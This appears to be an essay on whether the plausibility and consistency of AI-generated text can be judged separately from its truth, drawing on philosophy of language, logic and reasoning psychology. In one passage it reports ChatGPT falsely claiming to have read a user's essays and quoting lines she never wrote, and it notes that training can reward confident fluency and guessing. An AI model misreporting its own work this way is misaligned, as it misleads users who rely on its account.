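# Whether the plausibility of AI-generated text can be assessed apart from its truth

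## What do plausibility, consistency and truth mean for a generated text?

A generative system, today usually a language model, produces new text in response to a request. That text can be clear and convincing but still false. Readers who do not check every sentence rely on whether the text makes sense, is consistent, and sounds like the work of someone who knows the subject. Philosophers have long asked how far such qualities bear on truth, and researchers now study a version of this question through experiments on language models.

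Suppose a visitor to a mountain cabin at 7,500 feet asks how to cook pasta there and receives three notes. The true note reads:

> At 7,500 feet, air pressure is lower than at sea level, so water boils at a lower temperature and pasta takes longer to cook.

The false note reads:

> At 7,500 feet the air presses less on the water than at sea level, so the water boils at a higher temperature. Pasta cooks faster in it and should come out early.

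And the contradictory note:

> At 7,500 feet water boils at a lower temperature than at sea level, so pasta needs extra time. Because water boils at a higher temperature there than at sea level, take the pasta out early.

According to USDA's *High Altitude Cooking*, water boils at 212 °F at sea level and at about 198 °F at 7,500 feet. The University of Illinois Physics Van's *Boiling Pasta in Denver and New Orleans* (2007) explains that water boils once its vapour pressure matches the air pressure, which is lower on a mountain. A bigger flame boils the water away faster but doesn't make it hotter. Pasta takes up water more slowly at the lower temperature. The false note gets one step of this explanation backwards, but the rest of its reasoning is good, because hotter boiling water does cook food faster, as in a pressure cooker.

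All three notes are intelligible, meaning that a competent reader can tell what each of them says. This includes the contradictory note, since a reader must understand it to notice what is wrong with it. Internal consistency is the absence of contradiction among a text's own statements, and the contradictory note lacks it. Coherence also requires that the statements support or explain one another. "Water boils at a lower temperature up here, and pasta contains wheat" is consistent but not coherent. The false note is both, because its advice would follow if its claim about boiling were right. Correctness is the truth of what a text claims, and only the true note is correct throughout. To find that out, the visitor needs an outside check, which tests a claim against something other than the system's own output, such as a thermometer in the pot.

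Plausibility covers the qualities other than correctness, including two more, plausible style and plausible content. A text has plausible style if it reads as though a knowledgeable author wrote it. The notes are about equally plausible in style, with their exact altitude and brisk causal "so". A text has plausible content if its claims fit what the reader already believes, so plausible content varies from reader to reader, and a true claim can lack it. Douglas Walton, in *Abductive, presumptive and plausible arguments*, retells John Locke's story of a Dutch ambassador who told the king of Siam that water in the Netherlands froze hard enough in winter to bear an elephant. The king, who had never seen frost, concluded that the ambassador was lying.

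A contradictory text must contain a falsehood, but a consistent text can also be false. The claims that water boils at a lower temperature in the cabin and that it boils at a higher one cannot both be true, so at least one sentence of the contradictory note is false, and the visitor can know this from the note alone. A text is consistent if its statements could all be true together in some possible circumstances, which need not be the actual ones. Exchanging "lower" for "higher" in the true note and reversing the advice to match produces the false note, which is just as consistent.

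A contradiction also doesn't show which of the statements is false. The contradictory note opens with a correct explanation that the false note lacks, so a visitor who ranked the notes by consistency alone would put the false one first and end up with hard pasta.

The standard objection to treating coherence as a mark of truth is that a set of falsehoods can also be coherent. A review of Nicholas Rescher's *Presumption and the Practices of Tentative Cognition* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews traces this objection back at least to Bertrand Russell. Rescher, an American philosopher who wrote at length on plausibility, replies that true propositions must cohere with experience as well as with one another. The reviewer answers that experience can be illusory too. In the cabin example, someone would have to look at the thermometer to establish coherence with experience, so Rescher's reply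 concedes that coherence among the statements is not enough.

### Three uses of "plausible"

Welch (2017), in *Coping with Ethical Uncertainty*, surveys the technical literature on plausibility and finds several concepts with a family resemblance rather than a single one. Three uses of the word "plausible" matter for generated text.

Sometimes "plausible" means probable, given what one believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) identifies plausibility in this sense with a rational degree of belief, expressible as a number between 0 and 1. The same entry describes another use, in which a claim is plausible if there are enough initial grounds to investigate it, and plausibility is not a matter of degree. For example, in 1769 the chemist Joseph Priestley noted that a charged hollow sphere exerts no electrical influence inside itself, much as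 a hollow shell exerts no gravity inside itself, and suggested that electrical attraction might follow the same inverse-square law as gravity. His analogy singled out one hypothesis among many possible ones, and it did not have to make that hypothesis more likely than not to do so. Rapanta (2018), in *Teaching as abductive reasoning*, similarly describes making a belief plausible as making it available for further testing.

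In the remaining and weakest use, a claim is plausible if it merely sounds right. Lombardi, Nussbaum and Sinatra (2016) describe someone who hears an astronomer explain how a star explodes and finds the explanation plausible because the astronomer is a trustworthy source and delivers it in a compelling way. The astronomer's competence has a good deal to do with whether the explanation is true, but the delivery may have nothing to do with it. The philosopher P. D. Magnus draws a related distinction between plausibility of style and of content. CNRS's *Probable, Plausible, True*, an entry in a dictionary of argumentation, ties the origin of "plausible" to public approval, which fits this weakest use.

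Readers go wrong when they accept a claim because it sounds right and then act as if it were probable. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, graded plausibility in a way that guards against this fairly well. As Walton reports from the writings of Sextus Empiricus, a claim is plausible if it seems true, more plausible if it also fits with other things that seem true, and still more plausible if it has passed a test. For example, a man in a dim room sees a coil and takes it for a snake. He jumps over it, looks back and sees that it has not moved, which suggests a rope. But snakes sometimes lie still, so he prods it with a stick. The false note can reach the first grade with any reader who has not thought about boiling points, and the second with one whose other beliefs happen to agree with it. It fails to reach the third, which requires an outside check like prodding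 the coil.

Rescher's 1976 account is the best-known attempt to turn plausibility into a system of reasoning. He designed it for people with imperfect or conflicting information. A claim takes its plausibility from the reliability of its source, which may be a person, a memory or a principle such as simplicity. Welch explains that if sources rated 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 all support a claim, the claim normally gets 0.7, the highest rating. The most plausible claim available then stands as a presumption until a better one replaces it.

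Plausibility in this sense differs from probability. The probabilities of rival claims share a fixed total, so one can rise only if another falls, but a claim can become more plausible without making its rivals less so. Walton illustrates the difference with a court case that Greek writers used. Two men have fought, and each accuses the other of starting it. The smaller man argues that he would hardly attack someone so much stronger. The larger man argues that he would hardly attack someone so much weaker, knowing how it would look in court. Both arguments are plausible, though one of the men did start the fight.

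Rescher also held that a conclusion that follows from a consistent set of premises is at least as plausible as the least plausible premise. Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, gives two coin tosses as a counterexample. "The first toss will be heads" and "the second toss will be heads" together entail that both will be heads, but this conclusion is less plausible than either premise. Rescher requires the premises to be compatible with one another and with certain background facts, but he doesn't specify those facts, and the premises about the coin tosses are compatible anyway.

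The objection applies to long generated answers. If an answer makes twenty independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 36 per cent, but a weakest-premise rule would still rate the whole answer at 95 per cent. Rating claims by their source has the further drawback that the true note and the false note get the same score when one system writes both.

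### How a language model comes to write plausible text

Developers first train a language model to predict text. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes the procedure. The program receives a sequence of words, predicts the next one, and changes its internal weightings according to the difference between its prediction and the word that came next. It repeats this over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. When a user later types a request, the model generates a continuation piece by piece. The target in training is always the word on the page, even where, as *BOW* (2025) stresses, several words would have fitted. If someone mistakenly writes in a forum post that water boils at a "higher" temperature at altitude, training rewards the model for predicting "higher" there, even though the correct word is "lower".

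Generated text can pick up truth from the people who wrote the training text. Most people who write about boiling points get them right, so a model that predicts their sentences well will mostly get them right too. This fails for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, though each was plausible on its own.

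In the next stage, developers use ratings to adjust the model. People compare or score its answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Sometimes an automated judge (a language model that rates the output of language models) does the scoring. A conscientious rater may look up the boiling point of water at 7,500 feet, but the procedure doesn't require it. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, so training can end up rewarding confidence and fluency instead of accuracy, and that automated judges make the problem worse. A rating records approval, which is close to the etymological sense of "plausible". Still, Kalai and colleagues credit rating-based methods with reducing some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Presumably raters can recognize a familiar myth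 more easily than a wrong birthday for a stranger.

So neither stage has to compare a claim with the world, though some current training does. Developers also reward models for answers that a program can check, such as a number that matches a known solution or code that passes its tests. But this can favour guessing if a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero. Kalai and colleagues find that most of the tests developers use to compare models are scored this way. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so guessing never lowers the expected score.

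Many systems now also search for sources before they answer. A system that retrieves the USDA page can take the figure of 198 °F from it, and the sentence is then based on someone's measurement. But the finished note may be worded exactly like one written without a search, and the system can still misread a page or copy an error from it.

### Justification, reliance and trust

Whether a text is correct is a separate question from whether its reader is reasonable in believing it. Justification makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true. A reader who believes a false note in a cookbook she has always found reliable is justified, even though she is wrong. If she instead picked the right answer by tossing a coin, her belief would be true but unjustified. Justification also doesn't require ruling out every conceivable error. Rescher's *Epistemic Principles* (2017) distinguishes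 certainty beyond any possible doubt from certainty beyond reasonable doubt, and argues that even knowledge needs only the second.

Relying on something means expecting it to keep performing as it should. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) defines trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as an expectation of goodwill or commitment. People are disappointed when their car fails to start, but betrayed when a friend gives away a secret. Durán and Pozzi also separate trust, an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, a property of whoever or whatever is trusted. Zholia Alemi practised as a psychiatrist for over twenty years without a medical qualification, and her patients very likely trusted her all that time because they had no information that gave them reason to doubt her.

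Heersmink and colleagues worry about a similar mismatch with chatbots, whose conversational manner and fluent "I" can raise a user's trust without making the system more trustworthy. Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can be an object of trust in the full sense. On any view, though, trusting a model involves relying on it, and that reliance needs grounds. A person who wonders whether to trust a generative system is asking about those grounds.

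That leaves two questions. The first is whether a reader or an automated judge can assess a text's intelligibility, consistency, coherence and plausibility separately from its correctness. From the definitions alone, this looks easier for consistency than for plausible content, because whatever a reader already believes about boiling water, she also takes to be true. Even if these qualities can be assessed separately, they could still be evidence of correctness, just as smoke is a sign of fire when the fire is out of sight. The second question is what trust in a system could be based on if people assessed only these qualities. It might be based on the text's intelligibility, its agreement with other outputs, or the system's record with earlier requests. The text might also be useful without anyone having to believe it, as when a cook wants something to try and has a thermometer at hand.

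## Can a text be understood and checked for consistency without knowing whether it is true?

A cook who asks "Does water boil at a lower temperature up here?" understands her question before she knows the answer. The German logician Gottlob Frege used this fact in an argument in a 1919 essay, excerpted in *Passages from Frege's "Negation"*. He called what a sentence expresses a "thought", and held that several people can grasp the same thought. The cook's question expresses the same thought as the sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature up here." She grasps that thought before she knows whether it is true, so grasping it can't consist in recognising that it is true. Asserting a thought doesn't change it, so a reader can also grasp an assertion without accepting it.

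Conditional sentences and denials also suggest that someone can grasp a thought without judging it to be true. A juror can accept that a murder suspect is innocent if he was in Rome at the time, without knowing where he was or whether he did it. By Frege's count, the juror grasps three thoughts (the whole conditional and its two parts) but judges only the conditional to be true. People also need false thoughts, because nobody could deny that three is greater than five without grasping the thought that it is.

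In *Some Frege Passages*, Frege calls judgement the inward recognition that a thought is true. *Frege on Judgement and the Judging Agent* (van der Schaar, 2018) quotes a draft letter in which Frege says that judging is a process in somebody's mind, whereas being true doesn't depend on who knows it. A visitor to the cabin can therefore understand the false note and wrongly judge it true.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921) says that to understand a sentence is to know what would have to be the case for it to be true. Philosophers call this the sentence's truth condition. Someone can know it without knowing the sentence's truth value, which is whether the sentence is in fact true. The American philosopher Donald Davidson later proposed to describe whole languages in this way, with a theory that yields a statement like this for every sentence: "Drei ist größer als fünf" is true if and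 only if three is greater than five. This statement is correct although the German sentence is false, and it tells an English speaker what the German means.

The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that understanding must show in what speakers can do, and tied it to their ability to recognise what would verify a sentence. On his account, too, someone can understand a sentence without knowing whether it is true. The cook may know that a thermometer in the boiling pot would settle her question without having looked at it.

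### How much truth does understanding require?

Davidson also gave the best-known argument against fully separating understanding from judgements about truth. He imagined an interpreter with no dictionary who meets speakers of an unknown language and can observe which sentences they hold true, and when. Suppose they assent to a certain sentence whenever it rains. It might mean that it is raining, in which case they are right, or that the sun is shining, in which case they are wrong every time. Their behaviour fits both readings. She can't work out what they mean without assuming something about their beliefs, which she can't discover without knowing what they mean. To get started, she has to assume that they are right about most things and reason more or less as she does. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, a name Davidson thought misleading because he regarded the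 assumption as necessary for understanding anyone.

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, connects meaning with belief in another way. Some philosophers divide sentences into those that are true by their meaning alone and those that are true because of how the world is. Without a sharp division, he writes, meaning is "contaminated by theory, by what is held to be true". For example, "The physicists split an atom" is a contradiction to someone who uses "atom" for a particle that nothing can divide. The sentence stopped being a contradiction as physics changed, and it is hard to say whether people had revised a belief about atoms or the meaning of the word.

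The principle of charity requires speakers to be right about most things, but it doesn't require any particular sentence to be true. In Davidson's example, a companion sees a two-masted boat called a ketch sail by and admires the "yawl", which is a slightly different boat. He may have mistaken the boat, or he may use the word differently. The listener looks for the reading that makes best sense of everything else he says and does, and sometimes the best reading is that he has a false belief. But unless they agree on a good deal about boats, masts and sailing, his mistake wouldn't be about yawls at all.

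A reader of generated English is also in a much easier position than Davidson's interpreter. If someone negated every sentence on a page of true sentences from an encyclopedia, the whole page would be false, but readers would still understand it. If a person talked like that all day, her listeners would begin to wonder whether she used words in the usual way. But the words on the page keep their English meanings because English speakers have used them elsewhere, mostly to say true things. If Davidson is right, intelligibility depends on truth across a language, but that doesn't mean any single claim, or even any single page, has to be true for a reader to understand it.

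The interpreter looks for agreement with her own beliefs. If those beliefs are mostly true, so are the beliefs she attributes to others. Davidson argued that her beliefs must be mostly true, but this step is much more controversial. Without it, the principle of charity ties understanding to plausible content and only indirectly to correctness.

### Does generated text mean anything?

All this assumes that the false note about boiling water has a meaning. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that it doesn't, because words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produced them had suitable intentions, and language models lack them.

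In one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's cases, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, and they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat it was about. They then extend the point to all words, since any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" can be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada, and something about the speaker has to determine which variety is being used. These intentions can be implicit, so a child who has never thought about linguistic conventions can have them.

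Hattiangadi and Schoubye base their case that models lack even implicit intentions on how models process text. Software cuts the text into fragments and gives each one a number, without regard to which fragments carry meaning. The model then learns which numbers tend to follow which, and the same kind of program can learn sequences of amino acids. They also imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but wildly different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical properties as ours, a model trained on them would produce the same outputs, so they conclude that models are not sensitive to meaning. The assumption that the statistics would match is a strong one, though. English texts have their statistical properties partly because of the facts people write about, and it is unclear what else all those sentences could be about while keeping every pattern intact.

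Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions but deny that meaning requires them. If someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "rats" by mistake, she has said something false, and in a quiz she would lose the point. If her words needed a matching intention to mean anything, she would have said nothing. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a message meant for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm". If the nurse tests a patient at four, she can fairly claim to have followed his instructions.

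Stone and Stojnić argue that producing a word requires a certain history rather than intentions. An utterance contains the word "racket" if the process behind it selected that word from a learned vocabulary, and if a chain of earlier users connects that vocabulary entry to the word's first introduction. Waves that happen to carve "Spain" into the sand haven't selected anything, so they haven't produced a word. Language models learn their vocabulary from human text and select from it, so their outputs do contain words, with the usual meanings. They compare language models to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though it doesn't intentionally follow the rules of chess.

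Their account can also handle Sita without appealing to a separate intention. She selected the vocabulary entry for the animal, so her sentence was about an animal and was false. The parties also disagree about how models work. Hattiangadi and Schoubye write that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true of the number a word receives at the start, but as Stone and Stojnić explain, current models then compute a representation that varies with the context. During training, the representations of "racket" near "tennis" become different from those of "racket" near "din". Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still reply that sorting a word's occurrences by their neighbours is not enough to mean a flying mammal by "bat".

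The central question is whether a word's history can give it a meaning without any intention to continue that history. Suppose Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel in fact proved. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen infer that belonging to a community that uses a name is enough to refer with it, and that models may belong to one through their training text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer, following Saul Kripke, that Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. Stone and Stojnić reply that the aardvark's owner has coined a new word with an old spelling. They seem to be right on this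 point, and if so, the aardvark case doesn't show that keeping a word's meaning requires an intention.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go much further and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic and cognitive agent. They start from everyday observations, for example that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France. They also reject two common reasons for doubt. The first is that a system which predicts text must be *just* a text predictor, which they compare to inferring that Michael Jordan is just a basketball player because he is a basketball player. The second is that a system which makes bizarre mistakes can't have a mind, to which they reply that children make things up and give irrelevant answers all the time. Both arguments against chatbot minds are bad, but refuting them doesn't establish that ChatGPT has beliefs. Stone and Stojnić object that Cappelen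 and Dever never explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would be.

On Cappelen and Dever's view, a system that produces the false note has asserted something false, and we can then ask whether the system believed it. Stone and Stojnić hold that the note is false in the ordinary sense, though perhaps nobody asserted it. They point out that critics of chatbots rely on outputs having meaning. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT whether it was really reading the essays she had linked to. ChatGPT replied that it was reading every word, and quoted lines she had never written. Anyone who calls this reply false is treating it as a claim about her essays.

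Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that the note is, strictly speaking, neither true nor false. They say readers give it an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent user of English wrote it, much as someone might read a sentence into an ant's trail. On this view, calling the note intelligible means that readers can find such a meaning in it, and calling it false means that the claim they find there is false. On all three views, a visitor who follows the note will end up with hard pasta.

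The choice between the views matters when an output is ambiguous. Suppose someone asks whether any mammals can fly, and a model answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. Hattiangadi and Schoubye advise the reader to take "bat" as the animal, partly because the other reading would make the answer obviously false and so teach her nothing. On their view she can't misread the answer, because it has no meaning of its own. But a reader who always prefers the true reading will count too many of the system's answers as right. Anyone scoring a system's answers should therefore decide how to read each one before checking the facts.

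### Consistency with what?

Checking a text for consistency can require knowledge of the world, even though consistency concerns only how statements relate to one another. Take the sentence "She was born in 1950 and fought at Verdun." A reader who knows that the battle took place in 1916 will see a contradiction without knowing who the woman is, but a reader who has never heard of Verdun will find nothing wrong.

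A set of statements is formally consistent if no contradiction follows from it by logic alone. It is consistent with some background knowledge if no contradiction follows from the two together. The Verdun sentence is formally consistent, because the date of a battle can't be derived from logic alone. It is inconsistent with background knowledge that includes the date of the battle and the principle that people don't fight before they are born.

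The contradictory pasta note is also formally consistent. It places the boiling point at altitude both lower and higher than at sea level. In formal logic, "lower" and "higher" are two possibly unrelated relations, and a contradiction follows only with the added principle that nothing is both lower and higher than the same thing. Every competent English speaker knows this principle, so readers hardly notice using it. Most contradictions that people find in ordinary prose depend on background knowledge of this kind, which comes with the language. If Davidson is right that theory contaminates meaning, there is no sharp line between knowing the language and knowing some facts.

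Adding to the background can make a consistent text inconsistent, but never the reverse. If the background contains a mistake, the reader will reject some texts that are true. For example, the king of Siam found the ambassador's report of solid water inconsistent with his beliefs about water.

If the background contained every truth, consistency with it would be the same as correctness. A false statement would contradict the background, which would include its denial, while a text with only true statements would be consistent with it, since truths can't contradict one another. There are many cases between this extreme and formal consistency, and the more the checker knows, the closer a check for consistency comes to a check for truth.

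According to the false pasta note, the air presses less on the water and the water boils at a higher temperature. A reader who knows that water boils when its vapour pressure matches the air pressure, and that vapour pressure rises with temperature, can tell without measuring anything that these two claims conflict. But her knowledge already implies that water boils at a lower temperature when the air pressure is lower, so she has checked the note's truth as well as its consistency.

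Readers can also remove a contradiction by changing their interpretation. If a text says that a woman born in 1950 fought at Verdun, it may mean that she argued with her husband there on holiday, or played a soldier in a film. Charitable readers look for such interpretations because they know the battle took place in 1916, and they may explain away an error that the system really made.

### How hard is formal consistency to check?

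Formal consistency needs no knowledge of the world, but it can take an enormous amount of computation. Propositional logic, the simplest kind, deals with whole statements joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". Suppose a generated account of a party contains these four sentences:

> Ann or Ben came. If Ann came, Ben came. If Ben came, Cara came. Cara did not come.

Any three of the four sentences can be true together, but all four cannot. If Cara stayed away, so did Ben, and if Ben stayed away, so did Ann, which contradicts the first sentence. A checker who compares the sentences two at a time will miss the contradiction.

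One sure way to check consistency is to try every combination of true and false for the basic statements. The three basic statements about the party give 2³ = 8 combinations. In general, *n* basic statements give 2ⁿ combinations, so a hundred give about 1.27 × 10³⁰. A computer that tried a billion combinations a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

Better methods exist, and programs now solve many very large problems of this kind in industry. But in 1971 Stephen Cook proved that the problem is what computer scientists now call NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a proposed combination makes all the statements true, where "quickly" means in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the text's length. A method that always determined quickly whether such a combination exists would also give quick methods for many other hard problems.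 Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

First-order logic adds "every" and "some", which a checker needs for a principle like "nobody fights before being born". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that checking consistency in first-order logic is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine, for every set of first-order statements, whether the set is consistent. If the set is inconsistent, a program that works through all possible proofs will eventually find a contradiction. If the set is consistent, the program may run forever, and the user may never know whether it would eventually find one.

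These results rule out a complete method for all texts and, if the doubters are right, a quick one. They don't prevent a checker from finding the contradictions in an ordinary page, where most statements are simple. Translating the page into logical formulas is often harder, because somebody has to decide what each sentence means. But failing to find a contradiction in a long, complicated text is weaker evidence of consistency than it may seem.

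### What a reader has to know

A reader who knows English but nothing about boiling at altitude can understand each of the pasta notes and see that one of them contradicts itself. Once someone has translated a text into formulas, a program with no information about the world can check its formal consistency, within the limits just described. Judging whether a text's style is plausible takes some experience of how knowledgeable people write, but not knowledge of the facts they write about. Technical vocabulary complicates this a little, because a reader who doesn't know what vapour pressure is will only partly understand an explanation that relies on it.

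Judging coherence, or consistency given background knowledge, requires general knowledge. To see that the false note's advice follows from its claim about boiling, the reader must know that hotter water cooks food faster, but not how hot the water is. As with Frege's conditional about Rome, she accepts that pasta would cook faster if the water boiled at a higher temperature, without accepting that the water does. Whether such coherence makes the note more likely to be true is a separate question.

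Whether a reader can judge a text's plausibility separately from its truth depends on what she already believes. If she has no opinion about boiling at altitude, she can compare the note with her general beliefs about heat and mountains. If she already has an opinion on exactly this point, even a wrong one, judging whether the note is plausible is nearly the same as judging whether it is true. Experiments can test whether readers who could separate the two judgments actually do.

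To check whether a text is correct, a reader needs to know the facts at issue or other facts that imply them. In physics, a few general laws imply a great deal, so a reader who knows them can reject many false claims without looking anything up. A birthday can't be worked out from general laws. Each date that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai's birthday is intelligible and consistent with everything most people know, so a reader who doesn't already know the date has to look it up or ask him.

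## Do human readers and automated judges keep plausibility and truth apart?

A rater judges two qualities of a text separately if changing one changes only the rating for that quality. An experimenter can test this by varying one quality and holding the others fixed. She might give people the true and the false pasta notes, which are about equally clear, and ask how clearly each is written. If people who know that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain rate the false note as less clear, their opinion of its truth has affected their rating of its clarity.

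Ratings of ordinary answers can't show whether raters distinguish plausibility from truth. If ratings for consistency and correctness are correlated, the raters may have confused the two qualities, or the more consistent answers may really have been correct more often. An experimenter has to vary the qualities separately to tell these explanations apart.

### Logic and belief

Psychologists ran this kind of test on human readers long before anyone had generated text to rate. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, asked students whether a conclusion followed from two premises. They varied whether it did follow and, separately, whether it was believable. One of their valid arguments, slightly reworded, runs:

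> No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion follows because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes. If "cigarettes" and "addictive things" are swapped throughout, the argument stays valid, but its conclusion becomes "some cigarettes are not addictive", which few people believe. To make invalid arguments, Evans and colleagues kept the premises and swapped the two terms in the conclusion. Suppose no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. Everyone knows that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but that doesn't follow from these premises, because all the addictive things might be expensive cigarettes.

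The instructions told students to assume that the information they read was true, and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. This table gives the percentage who accepted each kind of argument:

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Second (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
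| Third (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

When the conclusion was believable, students in the first experiment accepted invalid arguments exactly as often as valid ones. On average, validity raised acceptance by 19 percentage points and believability raised it by 65. The effects were about 35 and 39 points in the second experiment, and about 36 and 50 in the third. So believability affected the students' judgments more than validity did, although Evans and colleagues had asked only about validity.

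In the first experiment, the arguments were set in prose passages of about 80 words, which might have distracted the students from the premises. The second experiment therefore gave one group the premises without the surrounding prose, and that group showed the same pattern. For the third, Evans and colleagues rewrote the instructions to stress that the conclusion had to follow from the given information alone, but this made little difference. When logic and belief conflicted, students answered correctly 27 per cent of the time in the first experiment, 48 per cent in the second and 43 per cent in the third.

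In the second experiment, 48 students explained their answer to a valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. Of the 29 who accepted it, 24 mentioned both premises, while only one of the 19 who rejected it did. Perhaps the students made errors because people check an argument only when they dislike its conclusion, and even then not always. Or they may have misunderstood "follows", and thought that a true conclusion follows if it is merely compatible with the premises, as the invalid conclusions were.

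The difference between the rates at which people accept valid and invalid arguments is a poor measure of how well they reason, because it also depends on how readily they say "valid". We therefore can't conclude from the table that people reason worse about conclusions they believe, even though they accepted valid and invalid arguments at more similar rates when the conclusions were believable. Suppose each argument gives a reader an impression of how valid it is, and these impressions vary along a bell curve, with valid arguments averaging one standard deviation higher than invalid ones. If a reader sets her threshold for saying "valid" at the average for valid arguments, she accepts 50 per cent of the valid arguments and 16 per cent of the invalid ones. If she lowers the threshold by one and a half standard deviations, she accepts 93 and 69 per cent. The difference shrinks from 34 points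 to 24, although she is just as good at telling the arguments apart.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, applied a model of this kind to 22 studies with 993 participants. They found that people accept an argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. Believability didn't generally change how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments, though it may for some people, depending on their reasoning ability. A reader with this bias will accept too many bad arguments for things she already believes, but should still do reasonably well at picking the better of two arguments whose conclusions she finds equally believable.

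An argument's validity also interferes with judgments of believability. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* reports experiments that asked people to judge quickly whether a conclusion was believable, not whether it followed. People took longer and made more mistakes when the argument's validity conflicted with the conclusion's believability. They had apparently registered the logic without meaning to.

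### Do readers believe whatever they understand?

Frege held that a reader can grasp a thought without accepting it. In 1991 the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, following Spinoza, proposed that people nevertheless begin by accepting whatever they understand. On this view, rejecting a statement is a later step that takes effort, so a tired or distracted reader may never get to it. Descartes, by contrast, thought that people first understand a statement and only then decide whether it is true. Gilbert's proposal doesn't contradict Frege, since a reader who has rejected a statement still understands it. But if Gilbert is right, readers start out biased in favour of any text they understand.

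*You don't have to believe everything you read* (Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann, 2008) describes the experiments behind the proposal. Gilbert and his colleagues taught people invented statements, for instance about an imaginary animal called a glark, and showed the word "true" or "false" for each one. On some trials people also had to press a key when they heard a tone. They later tended to misremember the false statements from these trials as true, but not the true ones as false. In another experiment, people read crime reports in which the colour of the ink marked some sentences as false. Readers who were short of time or had a second task recommended prison terms that shifted in the direction the false information suggested.

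Richter and colleagues object that nobody knows anything about glarks. Readers could not check statements about them against anything they knew, and could only memorise a label. Readers who forgot the label were left with the bare statement, which looks like somebody's claim. In ordinary reading, people compare what they read with what they know.

In their own experiments, Richter and colleagues therefore used statements on which readers already had beliefs. Readers rejected false statements efficiently, even while doing a second task. In two further experiments, people did a task in which the meaning of the statement was irrelevant, as it would be if they only had to check a word's spelling. False statements still interfered with "yes" responses, and true statements with "no" responses. Richter and colleagues call this an epistemic Stroop effect, after the finding that people are slow to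 name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The interference indicates that readers could not set truth aside, even when the task didn't require them to judge it.

They also cite work by the psychologist Murray Singer, whose participants read that Dorothy poured a bucket of water on a bonfire and that the fire grew hotter. Afterwards they were quicker to answer the question "Does water extinguish fire?" than people who had read a sequence without this causal puzzle. The readers seem to have retrieved the fact about water to make sense of the story.

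The two sets of results fit together fairly well. Readers check a claim quickly and easily when they can readily recall relevant knowledge, and otherwise they tend to go on believing what they have read. A physicist who reads the false pasta note is like Richter's participants. Someone who reads one of the birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 invented for Adam Kalai is like Gilbert's, except that the date isn't labeled as false.

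The quick check helps readers avoid false beliefs, but it makes it harder to get separate ratings of style and correctness. A rater who notices a false claim can't easily keep it from affecting her opinion of the answer's style. If she lacks the knowledge to spot the error, she has to base her rating of correctness on something else, and style is the easiest thing to use.

### Repetition and ease of reading

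People also rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. In a typical experiment, they read some trivia statements and later judge the truth of those statements mixed with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations, after a correction for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. Ratings rose for both true and false statements, with no significant difference in the size of the effect.

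The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people take this ease, which psychologists call fluency, as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* lists other things that make a claim easier to process, including a valid argument and text in a more legible colour. Unlike colour, a valid argument has some bearing on truth. But the evidence for fluency in general is weaker than the evidence for repetition. *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect* (Schmidt and Heck, 2026) reports that experiments varying the visual contrast of the text have had mixed results.

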